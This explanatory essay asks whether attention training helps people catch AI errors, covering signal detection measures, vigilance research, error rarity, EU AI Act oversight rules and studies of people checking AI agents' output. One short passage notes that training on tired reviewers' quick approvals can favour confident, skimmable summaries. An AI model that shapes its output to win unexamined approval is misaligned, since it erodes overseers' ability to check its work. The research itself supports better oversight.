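# Can training human overseers' attention improve detection of AI errors?

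## The question and the terms it needs

Human oversight of AI means that people check an AI system's output and can accept, correct or reject it. It works only if they notice the mistakes, which often occur within long stretches of otherwise correct output. One proposed improvement is to train the checkers' attention through meditation or computer exercises. Researchers have so far only partly answered the question of whether such training helps people catch more AI errors.

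Suppose an investment firm uses an AI system to extract figures such as revenue, debt and headcount from companies' annual reports. The system fills a spreadsheet with 500 figures, and 20 of them are wrong. One comes from the previous year's column, another is missing its minus sign, and a third is in millions where the report has thousands. An analyst goes through the sheet with the reports open and flags whatever looks wrong. The analyst is the *reviewer*, the person who checks AI output and can accept, correct or reject it. The share of items that contain an error, here 4%, is the *prevalence*. The firm does not know which figures are wrong, so it cannot tell how good the review is unless it adds *planted errors*, known mistakes that test whether the reviewer catches them.

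The system may also influence the review, for example by colouring doubtful figures amber and suggesting replacements. A reviewer makes an *omission error* by overlooking a wrong figure because it wasn't marked amber, and a *commission error* by replacing a correct figure with a wrong suggestion. Both errors can come from *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated system's output even when other evidence contradicts it. A reviewer shows *complacency* by opening the source reports less often than the system's reliability warrants.

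### Hits, false alarms and what lies behind them

Flagging a wrong figure is a hit, and letting it pass is a miss. Flagging a correct figure is a false alarm, and letting it pass is a correct rejection. If the analyst catches 14 of the 20 wrong figures, the *hit rate* is 0.70. If the analyst also flags 48 of the 480 correct ones, the *false-alarm rate* is 0.10. Because errors are rare in this sheet, 48 of the 62 flags are on correct figures, even though the analyst lets most correct figures pass.

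Signal detection theory separates two things that these rates combine, sensitivity and criterion. In its simplest form, the theory assumes that the reviewer has some amount of evidence that each figure is wrong. The evidence is stronger on average for wrong figures than for correct ones, but the two sets overlap, and each follows a bell curve of the same width. The reviewer flags any figure for which the evidence is above some cut-off. *Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and measures how well the reviewer tells errors from correct items. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the cut-off, measured from the midpoint between the curves. A reviewer with a higher c needs more evidence before flagging a figure, and so flags fewer.

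d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal distribution. For the analyst, z(0.70) is about 0.524 and z(0.10) is about −1.282. Subtracting the second value from the first gives a d′ of about 1.81. Adding the two values, halving the sum and changing its sign gives a c of about 0.38, so this analyst leans slightly towards letting figures pass.

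A higher hit rate alone does not show better discrimination, since a reviewer who flagged all 500 figures would catch every error. Less extreme versions of the same thing are harder to spot:

| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst above | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| Flags more readily | 0.80 | 0.167 | 1.81 | 0.06 |
| Discriminates better | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
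| The analyst, inattentive for one figure in five | 0.56 | 0.08 | 1.56 | 0.63 |

The reviewer who flags more readily finds two more errors than the analyst but also raises 32 more false alarms, and is no better or worse at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones. The reviewer who discriminates better finds the same two extra errors without the added false alarms, and a training programme should aim for this improvement.

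The last row assumes that the analyst pays no attention to a fifth of the figures and passes all of them. The hit and false-alarm rates then both fall by a fifth. Sensitivity drops and the criterion rises, even though the analyst has not decided to be more lenient. Fewer lapses would raise sensitivity and lower the criterion, producing more hits but also some more false alarms. If a trial reported only errors caught, readers could not tell whether a reviewer had fewer lapses or had become more suspicious.

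*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies this way of thinking to people who oversee AI. It treats effective oversight as reliable detection of errors plus effective intervention, so flagging an error does little good if nobody acts on it.

### Kinds of attention, and ways to train them

*Sustained attention* means keeping attention on one task over minutes or hours. It lets an analyst check the 400th figure as carefully as the fourth. When the task is to watch for rare signals, psychologists call this *vigilance*, and they call the decline in detection over time the *vigilance decrement*. *Selective attention* means picking out what matters and ignoring the rest, such as finding this year's consolidated revenue on a page crowded with other numbers. *Self-monitoring* here means noticing that one's mind has wandered. An analyst with good self-monitoring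 may drift off as often as anyone else, but realises sooner that they haven't taken in the last dozen rows, and goes back.

Meditation teachers distinguish two broad practices. In focused-attention meditation, the meditator chooses an object, usually the breath, and tries to keep attention on it. The meditator repeatedly notices that attention has drifted and brings it back, so the exercise works on both sustained attention and self-monitoring. In open-monitoring meditation, the meditator watches thoughts, sounds and sensations come and go without choosing an object or following any of them. The amount of practice ranges from ten minutes a day with a phone app to retreats with many hours of meditation a day for weeks or months.

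Eight-week mindfulness courses fall between those extremes. The best known is mindfulness-based stress reduction, which Jon Kabat-Zinn began teaching at the University of Massachusetts in 1979. Participants typically meet once a week for about two and a half hours and also practise at home. They do sitting meditation, gentle yoga and a slow mental survey of the body. Kabat-Zinn designed the course for stress and chronic pain, so someone who scores better on an attention test afterwards may just be calmer or sleeping better.

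Computerised attention training looks more like an ordinary laboratory test. A person might see hundreds of digits and press a key for each one except 3, while the program raises the difficulty as their score improves. Other programs train working memory, the ability to hold and update a few items in mind. These exercises are easier to standardise than meditation and, at least superficially, more like review work. But people may improve only at the exercises themselves.

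### Who wants attentive reviewers, and who would train them

The EU's AI Act already requires something like attentiveness in the human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a class that includes certain uses in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. A tool that copies figures out of company reports would usually fall outside this class. The European Commission's *Article 14*, as consolidated in July 2026, requires the companies that develop high-risk systems (providers) to supply them in a form that lets overseers detect anomalies and "remain aware" of automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisations that use the systems (deployers) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

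The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the application of both articles without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how they are used, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they belong to regulated products. The regulation also softened a more general training duty. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

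In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, the behavioural scientist Hallsworth complains that the Act does not address whether overseers will have the skills, attention or motivation for the work. This is too harsh about skills, given Article 26, but it holds for attention, because neither article limits how long one person may keep checking or specifies what the training should contain. Hallsworth also distinguishes having too much material to verify from having too little to keep the mind engaged, two problems that need nearly opposite remedies. Attention training is more plausibly a remedy for boredom than for an impossible workload.

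Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. Researchers often understand this bias as a lack or misplacement of attention. Laux and Ruschemeier see a mismatch in the Act, because the provider has to enable awareness of the bias but the bias arises in the deployer's workplace. They also expect enforcement to be hard, because for many oversight decisions nobody can establish what the unbiased answer would have been. Figures extracted from a report can be checked against it, but hit rates are much harder to calculate for recommendations about whom to hire. Awareness of a bias also differs from attention, since an analyst may know that people over-rely on AI and still read row 400 without taking it in.

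The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has looked at the overseer's state of mind more directly. Its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (EDPS, 2025) counts oversight as effective only when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, and warns that operators may not be in a fit psychological or cognitive state to take over when something goes wrong. It recommends training on how the system works, examples of its failures, the procedures for approving or rejecting output, and the purpose of the review, but does not list attention training. Depending on the context, instructors might also tell operators to watch especially for false positives or for false negatives, which in signal detection terms mainly moves the criterion.

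It does appear, under another name, in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026). The paper concerns AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, such as editing files or running code, with little human direction. An agent produces plans, actions and reports faster than its user can read them, and repeatedly asks for approval, until the user approves without really looking. Over a longer period, they argue, the user also loses the skill that checking requires, because the agent now does the work that kept the skill fresh. They take this argument from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge and put it as "oversight degrades the overseer". In 1983 Bainbridge described an "irony of automation", in which the more a system can do by itself, the less ready its operator is to step in when it fails.

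Developers commonly train models on human feedback. If they treat a tired reviewer's quick approvals as a sign of success, training can favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, and those summaries then get more quick approvals.

Decades of research on automation support the general worry that people lose skill and awareness, but Mitchell and colleagues rely heavily on personal accounts, including a blog post and an anonymous Reddit post, for the claim that people who oversee today's agents struggle to stay attentive. To the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, they reply that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. This difference is a good reason to think that overseeing agents is harder than using a search engine, but a weaker reason to think that people get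 steadily worse at it.

One of their many proposed remedies is "self-monitoring training", which would teach people to recognise when their attention is flagging and they have stopped scrutinising what they approve. They cite two works for it, an article on fast and slow thinking in humans and machines and a study of AI use and critical thinking. Neither is a trial of attention training. They also observe that breaks, task rotation and planted errors still work when a reviewer's judgement has declined, because these measures do not depend on that judgement at the time. Self-monitoring is not among their examples, and it is hard to see how it could be, since it relies on tired people noticing that they are tired.

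### From training to errors caught

Nobody appears to have published a trial that trained people's attention and then counted the AI errors they caught. The case for training has to run through four links instead, and it fails if any of them does:

1. Lapses of attention cause reviewers to miss errors.
2. Training reduces those lapses.
3. The reduction carries over to review work.
4. The gain is large enough to matter.

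Attention training can recover only the misses that lapses cause, and the analyst's six missed figures may have had other causes. An analyst can look hard at a number without knowing that the company has since restated it, or may have only eight seconds for each row. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax and welfare records to issue automated debt notices between 2016 and 2019, many staff processed notices without proper review. The European Union paper attributes this partly to targets that put volume ahead of accuracy, and meditation would not have changed those targets.

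Whether training appears to reduce lapses depends on the comparison group. People tend to do better the second time they take a test, and volunteers who have just finished a course they believe in may try harder. A comparison group on a waiting list also takes the test twice, which controls for practice but not for belief or effort. An *active control* group gets another programme of similar length and appeal, such as relaxation classes, so any remaining difference is more likely to come from the attention training.

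Psychologists call it transfer when improvement carries over from a trained task to another task. *Near transfer* is improvement on a task that resembles the trained one, as when someone who has practised withholding a key press for the digit 3 gets better at withholding it for the letter X. *Far transfer* is improvement on a task that differs more from the trained one, and catching more wrong revenue figures would be an example. Meditation would require even farther transfer, because watching the breath resembles neither the laboratory test nor checking the spreadsheet.

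Researchers usually report the size of a gain as *Hedges' g*, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples. If 20 trained reviewers catch an average of 15 errors each, 20 controls catch 14, and the standard deviation within each group is 2.5, the uncorrected value is 1 ÷ 2.5 = 0.40. The correction multiplies this by 1 − 3/(4N − 9), where N is the total number of people, giving about 0.39. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained reviewer then does better than roughly 65% of the controls. Hedges' g is not interchangeable with d′, which is also measured in standard deviations but compares wrong items with correct ones rather than one group of people with another.

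Trials of attention training mostly report the effect size g for scores on attention tests. A g of 0.39 on such a test might mean that a reviewer catches one more wrong figure in a sheet of 500, or no more at all. The firm would have to weigh any gain against the time the training takes, which for an eight-week course is about 20 hours per reviewer in classes alone.

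## Why detection declines over time and when errors are rare

Psychologists have studied how lapses of attention lead to missed errors since the Second World War. British aircrews over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for hours, looking for small blips that indicated German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, yet they missed more blips the longer they watched. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich et al., 2025), the psychologist Norman Mackworth was officially asked to explain this in 1943.

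Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a clock and reported the results in *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). A pointer moved round a blank white dial, one step each second. Twelve times in each half-hour, or in less than 1% of its movements, it jumped two steps, and the watcher had to report the jump. Watchers caught about 84% of the jumps in the first half-hour, 74% in the second, 73% in the third and 72% in the fourth, so most of the decline occurred between the first and second half-hours.

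Later experiments found the same pattern in many other tasks. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter written with tank crews in mind, the decline is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. An analyst who starts checking a 500-row spreadsheet at 9:00 might reach their lowest detection rate by 9:30.

Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline, as Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. Watchers who took a half-hour break after their first half-hour recovered completely. Others waited for a telephone message, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Waiting for it made them perform worse overall, but their performance rose sharply when it arrived. A third group saw a display of an aircraft supposedly entering a danger zone, with a warning to be on high alert and expect more signals,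 but the warning made no difference.

### What makes the decline steeper

People miss more signals, and get worse faster, when items arrive quickly. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several experiments that found this effect even when the share of items that were signals stayed constant, so a smaller share of signals in a faster stream doesn't fully explain it. Irregular timing also hurts detection, probably because people can no longer rest for a moment between items.

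Detection declines more when a task combines memory load with a fast pace. A *simultaneous* task presents everything needed for the judgement at once, while a *successive* task requires the observer to compare each item with a standard held in memory. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes a 1979 experiment in which Raja Parasuraman tested both kinds. Listeners either picked out a tone buried in a burst of noise (simultaneous) or noticed when a repeated tone was slightly louder than usual (successive). The sounds came 15 or 30 times a minute for 45 minutes. Hits and false alarms fell in all four conditions, but sensitivity fell only in the successive task at the faster rate.

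Checking a spreadsheet against a report is a simultaneous task if both are on the screen. It is more like a successive task if the analyst has to remember a figure while scrolling through 200 pages. The analyst also sets their own pace, unlike almost everyone in these experiments, so the findings on speed apply most directly to reviewers who work through a queue to meet a quota.

Detection declines faster for weak signals, such as a missing minus sign, than for strong ones, such as a revenue figure a thousand times too large. People also detect fewer signals when they don't know where one will appear, and they respond by concentrating on the places where signals have been most common. For example, a reviewer who has found three errors in the debt column may read that column carefully and skim the rest.

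Researchers understand the effect of complexity less well. In one well-known experiment, watching three displays instead of one caused detection to decline from the first signal. In other experiments, observers watched up to 36 sources for hours with little or no decline, but they missed many signals throughout, so a stable detection rate is not necessarily high.

### Is checking numbers like watching a clock?

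Most of this research used lights, tones and shapes, but Gyles, Yamani and McCarley used numbers in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, which makes their experiment unusually relevant to the analyst. They asked online participants to imagine monitoring a computer network for attacks. Participants saw a new set of four three-digit readings every 1.5 seconds, and 20% of the sets came from attacks. Readings averaged 490 in normal conditions and 510 during an attack, with a standard deviation of 20 in both. Participants had to judge each set as a whole and press the space bar if it looked malicious. They did this for 12 minutes without feedback.

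The analysis covered 180 people and compared the first four minutes with the last four. The hit rate fell by one percentage point and the false-alarm rate by slightly less, and neither change was clearly different from zero. Gyles and colleagues also fitted a model in which a participant either attends to the numbers or lapses and guesses. In that model, the estimated lapse rate did rise, from 5% to 7%, and the share of lapses on which participants guessed "attack" fell from 70% to 56%. Participants also got slightly better at estimating the averages, which partly made up for the extra lapses.

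If an attentive participant catches 75% of attacks, the extra lapses and the more negative guesses together make them miss about one more attack in every hundred. Twelve minutes is short, and a signal rate of 20% is far higher than the analyst's 4%, so the effect could well be larger in longer, duller reviews. But earlier experiments with numbers and letters gave very inconsistent results, and in a few of them people improved with time, so the steep decline on Mackworth's clock may not occur when people review a spreadsheet.

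### Rival explanations, and what each implies for training

The best-known explanation is that attention depends on a limited supply of mental resources, which monitoring uses up faster than the brain can replace them. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews defend a version of this in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008). On this view, a task that looks dull is exhausting, and performance recovers after a break because the supply has been restored. Training would help if it enlarged the supply or reduced how much of it monitoring uses. The benefit should then appear mainly late in a session and on demanding tasks.

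Mackworth's telephone call is hard to reconcile with this explanation. If people had run out of mental resources, a message to try harder should not have helped, although defenders of the explanation could reply that people had some resources left and briefly used them.

Other psychologists think the supply of attention stays constant, but people stop directing it at the task because the work is dull and their minds wander. Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2015) proposed that control over attention weakens with time, so more of a person's unchanged capacity goes to mind wandering. Gyles and colleagues cite Zanesco, Denkova and Jha (2024) among several teams who found that lapses of attention become more common with time on task and are associated with worse performance. That association does not establish which comes first, since people who are doing badly may also lose interest. Still, this explanation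 is the most favourable to meditation, because meditators practise noticing that their mind has wandered and bringing it back. If it is right, training should reduce lapses throughout a session and make the decline in detection shallower.

Opportunity-cost theories treat drifting off as closer to a decision. The mind keeps comparing the value of continuing with the value of doing something else, and after 300 correct figures in a spreadsheet, doing something else seems more worthwhile. Two recent experiments support a role for motivation. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, report that greater motivation and interest reduced both the rise over time in media multitasking and mind wandering and the decline in performance. If these theories are right, attention training would do little unless it made people find the work more worthwhile. Without an active control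 group, researchers could also mistake extra motivation for better attention.

The remaining explanation is that people adjust their expectations, which involves no failure of attention. They often begin a monitoring task expecting more signals than they get. As they learn how rare signals are, their criterion for reporting one rises and their hit rate falls. A. Craig reanalysed 30 published studies in 1978 and found strong support for this kind of adjustment. Meditation would not obviously affect it. Telling people the true error rate at the start might remove the decline, but possibly by making them miss more errors from the beginning.

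These explanations are compatible. Klein and Feltmate expect several to operate at once, to different degrees in different tasks, and Lupiáñez and colleagues hold much the same view. This is probably correct, but it makes it hard to use the theories to predict whether a given reviewer would benefit from training. It is more practical to ask how much of the decline comes from a higher criterion, and how much from worse discrimination or lapses.

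### Does sensitivity really fall?

The argument over whether sensitivity (d′) falls during a vigilance task started in 1963, when two teams applied signal detection theory and got opposite answers. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found a rising criterion and no change in d′. Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor, who used a clock whose hand occasionally paused, found that d′ fell. Parasuraman's experiment seemed to settle the matter by confining the loss of sensitivity to fast tasks that load memory. In 1995, Judi See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in the vast majority. The average drop from the start of a session to the end was 0.71 standard deviations, and it was not limited to fast tasks that load memory.

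In 2016 Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued that much of this evidence was an artefact. A rising criterion should lower both hits and false alarms, while falling sensitivity should lower hits or raise false alarms. But people in vigilance experiments often make almost no false alarms to begin with, so when their criterion rises, only their hits appear to fall. The calculated d′ then drops even if their sensitivity hasn't changed.

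Suppose a reviewer checks two blocks of items, each with 240 correct ones, and their true sensitivity (d′) stays at 3.93. In the second block they become more cautious about flagging errors, so their hit rate falls from 0.80 to 0.60 and their true false-alarm rate falls from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,500. The researcher will most likely see no false alarms in either block. Because z(0) is undefined, researchers usually replace the zero with a small value. Half a false alarm in 240 gives a z of about −2.87 in each block. The calculated d′ is then 0.84 + 2.87 = 3.71 in the first block and 0.25 + 2.87 = 3.12 in the second, so sensitivity seems to have dropped by 0.59 when it has not changed.

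Thomson and colleagues tested the idea by making false alarms more common. Participants watched a stream of words and responded to any that named a four-legged animal. For one group, some of the non-targets named creatures without four legs, which were much easier to mistake for targets than the names of household objects. When the researchers compared responses to targets and to these lures alone, they found a rising criterion and no loss of sensitivity. When they pooled all the non-targets, sensitivity again appeared to fall.

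Fraulini and colleagues (2017), in *A critical examination of the research and theoretical underpinnings*, objected to the theory, methods and procedure of this work. Klein and Feltmate agree with them that Thomson and colleagues ignored large parts of the literature, and think it is unwarranted to reject sensitivity loss entirely. They accept that low false-alarm rates can make sensitivity appear to decline when it hasn't. Lapses can have the same effect, as the inattentive analyst in the earlier table illustrates.

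A newer method tries to separate these causes by varying how obvious the signals are. For example, the errors might range from a figure that is 1% too high to one that is a thousand times too high. Plotting the share of errors flagged against their size gives an S-shaped curve. A stricter criterion shifts the curve toward larger errors, because the reviewer needs a larger discrepancy before flagging. Lower sensitivity makes the curve less steep. Lapses lower its top end, because an inattentive reviewer misses even enormous errors.

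McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, applied this method to 99 young adults and found all three changes. Later studies weakened the case for lost sensitivity. Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2022), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, reanalysed data from 553 people on a different task and attributed the decline to changes in criterion and lapse rate. McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, tested 356 people under conditions meant to produce a loss of sensitivity, with visual noise and 40 trials a minute. They found a stricter criterion, more lapses and decisive evidence against lower sensitivity. They also traced an apparent loss of sensitivity in an earlier study to a badly specified model.

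Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with a different method in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*. Participants had to label every image in a stream as either short or long, so the researchers could distinguish a failure to respond from a "no". The criterion rose over time, while d′ did not change significantly. Participants also failed to respond more often, but this did not account for the change in criterion.

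There is still some evidence on the other side. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, d′ fell by about 1.1 standard deviations over an 18-minute task, but by only 0.4 among people who received regular feedback. The experiment used conventional d′, which cannot separate lapses from a real loss of discrimination. Whichever caused the decline, the feedback result suggests that much of it is avoidable.

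The evidence now suggests that detection usually declines because people adopt a stricter criterion and lapse more often, though sensitivity may also fall in some demanding tasks. This affects how to interpret meditation trials, many of which measure accuracy with A′, an alternative to d′ that researchers long considered safer because it seemed to make fewer assumptions. Simulations by McCarley, Yamani and Gyles (2021) showed that A′ falls when the criterion moves away from neutral in either direction, even if sensitivity is constant. *Executive control and felt concentrative engagement following intensive meditation training* (Zanesco, King and colleagues, 2013) used A′ to measure the accuracy gain it reported after a month-long retreat, so that gain need not mean that participants became better at discriminating.

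### When errors are rare

Reviewers are more likely to miss an error when errors are rare, regardless of how long they have been working. Even in the first ten minutes, a reviewer may miss a larger share of the errors in a sheet with few errors than in a sheet with many.

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005) that people miss more targets when targets are rare. They asked people to look for a tool among pictures of other objects on a cluttered background. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The displays were no harder when tools were rare, but people found a tool so seldom that they began to answer "no" very quickly.

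When a firm improves its AI system, errors become rarer for its reviewers. At Wolfe's miss rates, reviewers checking 1,000 items would miss 16 errors if there were 100, and 3 if there were 10. The firm is better off overall, but each remaining error is more likely to get through. These miss rates come from visual search for tools and will not carry over exactly to spreadsheets.

The main cause seems to be a shift in the criterion, which is how much evidence people need before they report a target. Wolfe and colleagues followed up with simulated baggage X-rays in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007). When targets were rare, people missed more of them but also made fewer false alarms, and their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not change. Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun had seen the same pattern in a 1969 vigilance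 task, where hits and false alarms both rose as they increased the share of signals from 2% to 36%.

A strict criterion can be perfectly sensible. Under the simple model from the previous section, the best cut-off depends on the prevalence p and on how costly the two kinds of mistake are:

c = ln[((1 − p) ÷ p) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)] ÷ d′

The analyst has a d′ of 1.81, and 4% of the figures are wrong. The table shows how many of the 20 wrong figures the analyst catches and how many of the 480 correct figures the analyst wrongly flags.

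| Cut-off | c | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst's actual one | 0.38 | 14 | 48 |
| Best if a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm | 0.48 | 13 | 40 |
| Best if both cost the same | 1.76 | 4 | 2 |

An analyst who wanted only to be right as often as possible would catch 4 errors and miss 16, making 18 mistakes in all, compared with 54 for the actual analyst. People who learn from experience that flags are usually wrong are adapting to their situation, but the firm may care far more about misses than they do.

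The other part of the explanation is that people searching a cluttered image give up sooner when they rarely find anything. Wolfe and Michael Van Wert (2010) separated the decision to stop searching from the criterion for judging individual items, and found that prevalence affects both. An analyst who stops early might match a figure to the first similar number in the report without checking the year or the footnote. Being more willing to flag errors would not help in that case, because the analyst has not looked at the text that would reveal the error.

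Some misses are slips of the hand. When Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) let people correct their previous answer, the prevalence effect largely disappeared, apparently because people had been pressing "no" in a rhythm and noticing the target a moment too late. But when Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) allowed corrections in a harder search resembling baggage screening, many of the misses remained. An "undo" button would probably help a reviewer who clicks "approve" 500 times, but it would not eliminate misses.

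Professionals show the effect too. Wolfe and colleagues (2013) found it in newly trained airport screeners. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested it in breast cancer screening by adding 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half contained cancer, they missed 12%.

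The 18-point gap may overstate the effect of rarity, because in the second reading the radiologists knew that they were in an experiment and a false alarm had no consequences for a patient. An earlier study by David Gur and colleagues (2003) varied the prevalence of abnormalities in chest images between 2% and 28% and found no significant effect on accuracy. But they measured accuracy across all possible cut-offs for calling an image abnormal, which would hide a change in the cut-off that radiologists actually used.

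### What attention training could change

Training is most likely to help by reducing lapses. If it did, reviewers would catch more errors from the start, and if it also slowed the growth in lapses, detection would decline less over a session. The gain depends on how often reviewers lapse before training. For the analyst who is inattentive for one figure in five, perfect attention would raise the hit rate from 0.56 to 0.70. For participants like those in Gyles and colleagues' study, who lapsed on 7% of trials by the end, it would add only one or two percentage points.

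There is much less reason to expect attention training to change a criterion that people have fitted to a low error rate. A reviewer could give every figure full attention and still pass the doubtful ones, because the last 200 doubtful ones turned out to be fine. Wolfe and colleagues had more success with short bursts of practice in which targets were common and people received feedback, which changes reviewers' expectations rather than their ability to concentrate.

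Early stopping may be an intermediate case. Someone who has practised noticing their own impulses might plausibly notice the urge to move on and read the footnote instead. But this would require training to affect how thoroughly people search as well as how long they stay on task, and the standard tests of sustained attention do not measure thoroughness.

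## Why people miss errors in AI output

To catch a wrong revenue figure in an AI system's output, an analyst has to look at the figure and at the right page of the report, understand which number belongs in the cell, compare the two numbers, doubt the system's answer enough to reject it, and then flag or correct it. The review can fail at any of these steps, and only some of the failures involve sustained attention.

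A wrong figure can go unflagged in a spreadsheet for several reasons, and the spreadsheet looks the same in every case. The analyst's mind may have wandered, so they never really looked at the figure. They may have looked carefully but not known that the company changed its definition of revenue last year. The report they were checking against may not contain the number, which leaves nothing to compare. Or they may have found a different number but assumed that the AI system had a better source, or let the error go because each flag means filling in a form.

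### Where checks of an AI agent's work fail

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) traced these failures step by step in *Looks Fine to Me*. They asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code passed the task's automatic checks despite a hidden defect. In two others, the checks failed and revealed the defect, and in the remaining two, the code was correct. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

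In one task, the agent wrote code to add up a member's charges, but the code ignored refunds. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance was not zero. Rerunning the supplied example might not have revealed the error.

Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results. The other 43 failed in different ways:

| What the participant did | Tasks |
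|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as running the supplied example again | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the one in the code | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

Lapses of attention could explain some of the cases where people ran only the required checks or overlooked evidence in front of them. But in more than half of the failures, people did extra checks that were too general to reveal the defect. Better concentration might have helped them think of a more specific test, but so might knowing more about Python or billing.

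It was hard to tell who was checking well. People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, although some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code. They also spent a larger share of their time on the successful tasks not typing, which is consistent with reading and thinking. Participants wore glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded their heart rate and breathing, but none of these measures reliably separated success from failure. Confidence didn't reliably separate them either, since participants rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures.

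After participants had seen their earlier results, their success rate rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three. They were no more likely to do extra checks (about 92% did in each half), but they recognised defects more often. Their capacity for sustained attention is very unlikely to have grown within one session. They had probably learned what kind of mistake to look for or begun to expect a trap.

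### When the reviewer doesn't know enough

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) used a task very similar to the analyst's. It showed 2,784 people in the United States tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure for one year and one category of emissions, presented as extracted by AI, and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written the figures, basing the wrong ones on errors that language models had made with such reports. Each person checked ten figures. The researchers scored the last seven checks, in which four of the figures were wrong.

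Participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of the figures that came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required applying the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, even though those rules were printed on every screen. In another table, the AI's figure was right, but people could confirm this only if they knew about two methods of accounting for purchased electricity. Only 21% of participants judged that figure correctly.

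These numbers allow a rough estimate of the most that better attention could achieve. Suppose that every missed typing mistake was due to a lapse in attention, and that anyone whose attention lapsed accepted the figure. Since people caught 82% of typing mistakes, the lapse rate would be 18%. If lapses were equally common for every table, eliminating them would raise the hit rate from 82% to 100% for typing mistakes and from 77% to 94% for figures from the wrong year or category, but only from 31% to 38% for errors that depended on the rules. The real gains would probably be smaller, because some people who missed a typing mistake were presumably paying attention.

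Knowledge mattered in the programming study too. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These percentages are imprecise because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

### When there is little to check against

When an AI agent searches the web, its user may have no obvious source to check the answer against. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in three studies using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that operates a web browser for its user. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

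In the first study, participants used the agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six of these, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the correct answer. Participants could read the agent's record of its actions, but they found such records long and repetitive. One participant saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

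In the second study, the researchers replaced the long record with three kinds of summary and asked people to judge finished answers. People caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. Each format came with different questions, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's procedure looked reasonable. But a reasonable procedure can still go wrong at one step, for example if the agent visits the right page and doesn't scroll down far enough.

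The researchers then built an interface that linked a checklist to the relevant parts of the record, and tested it with 12 new people. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong. People took an average of 230 seconds to reject a wrong answer with the new interface and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old one. The difference has a Hedges' g of 0.18 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 0.94), so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a moderate loss of accuracy to a large gain.

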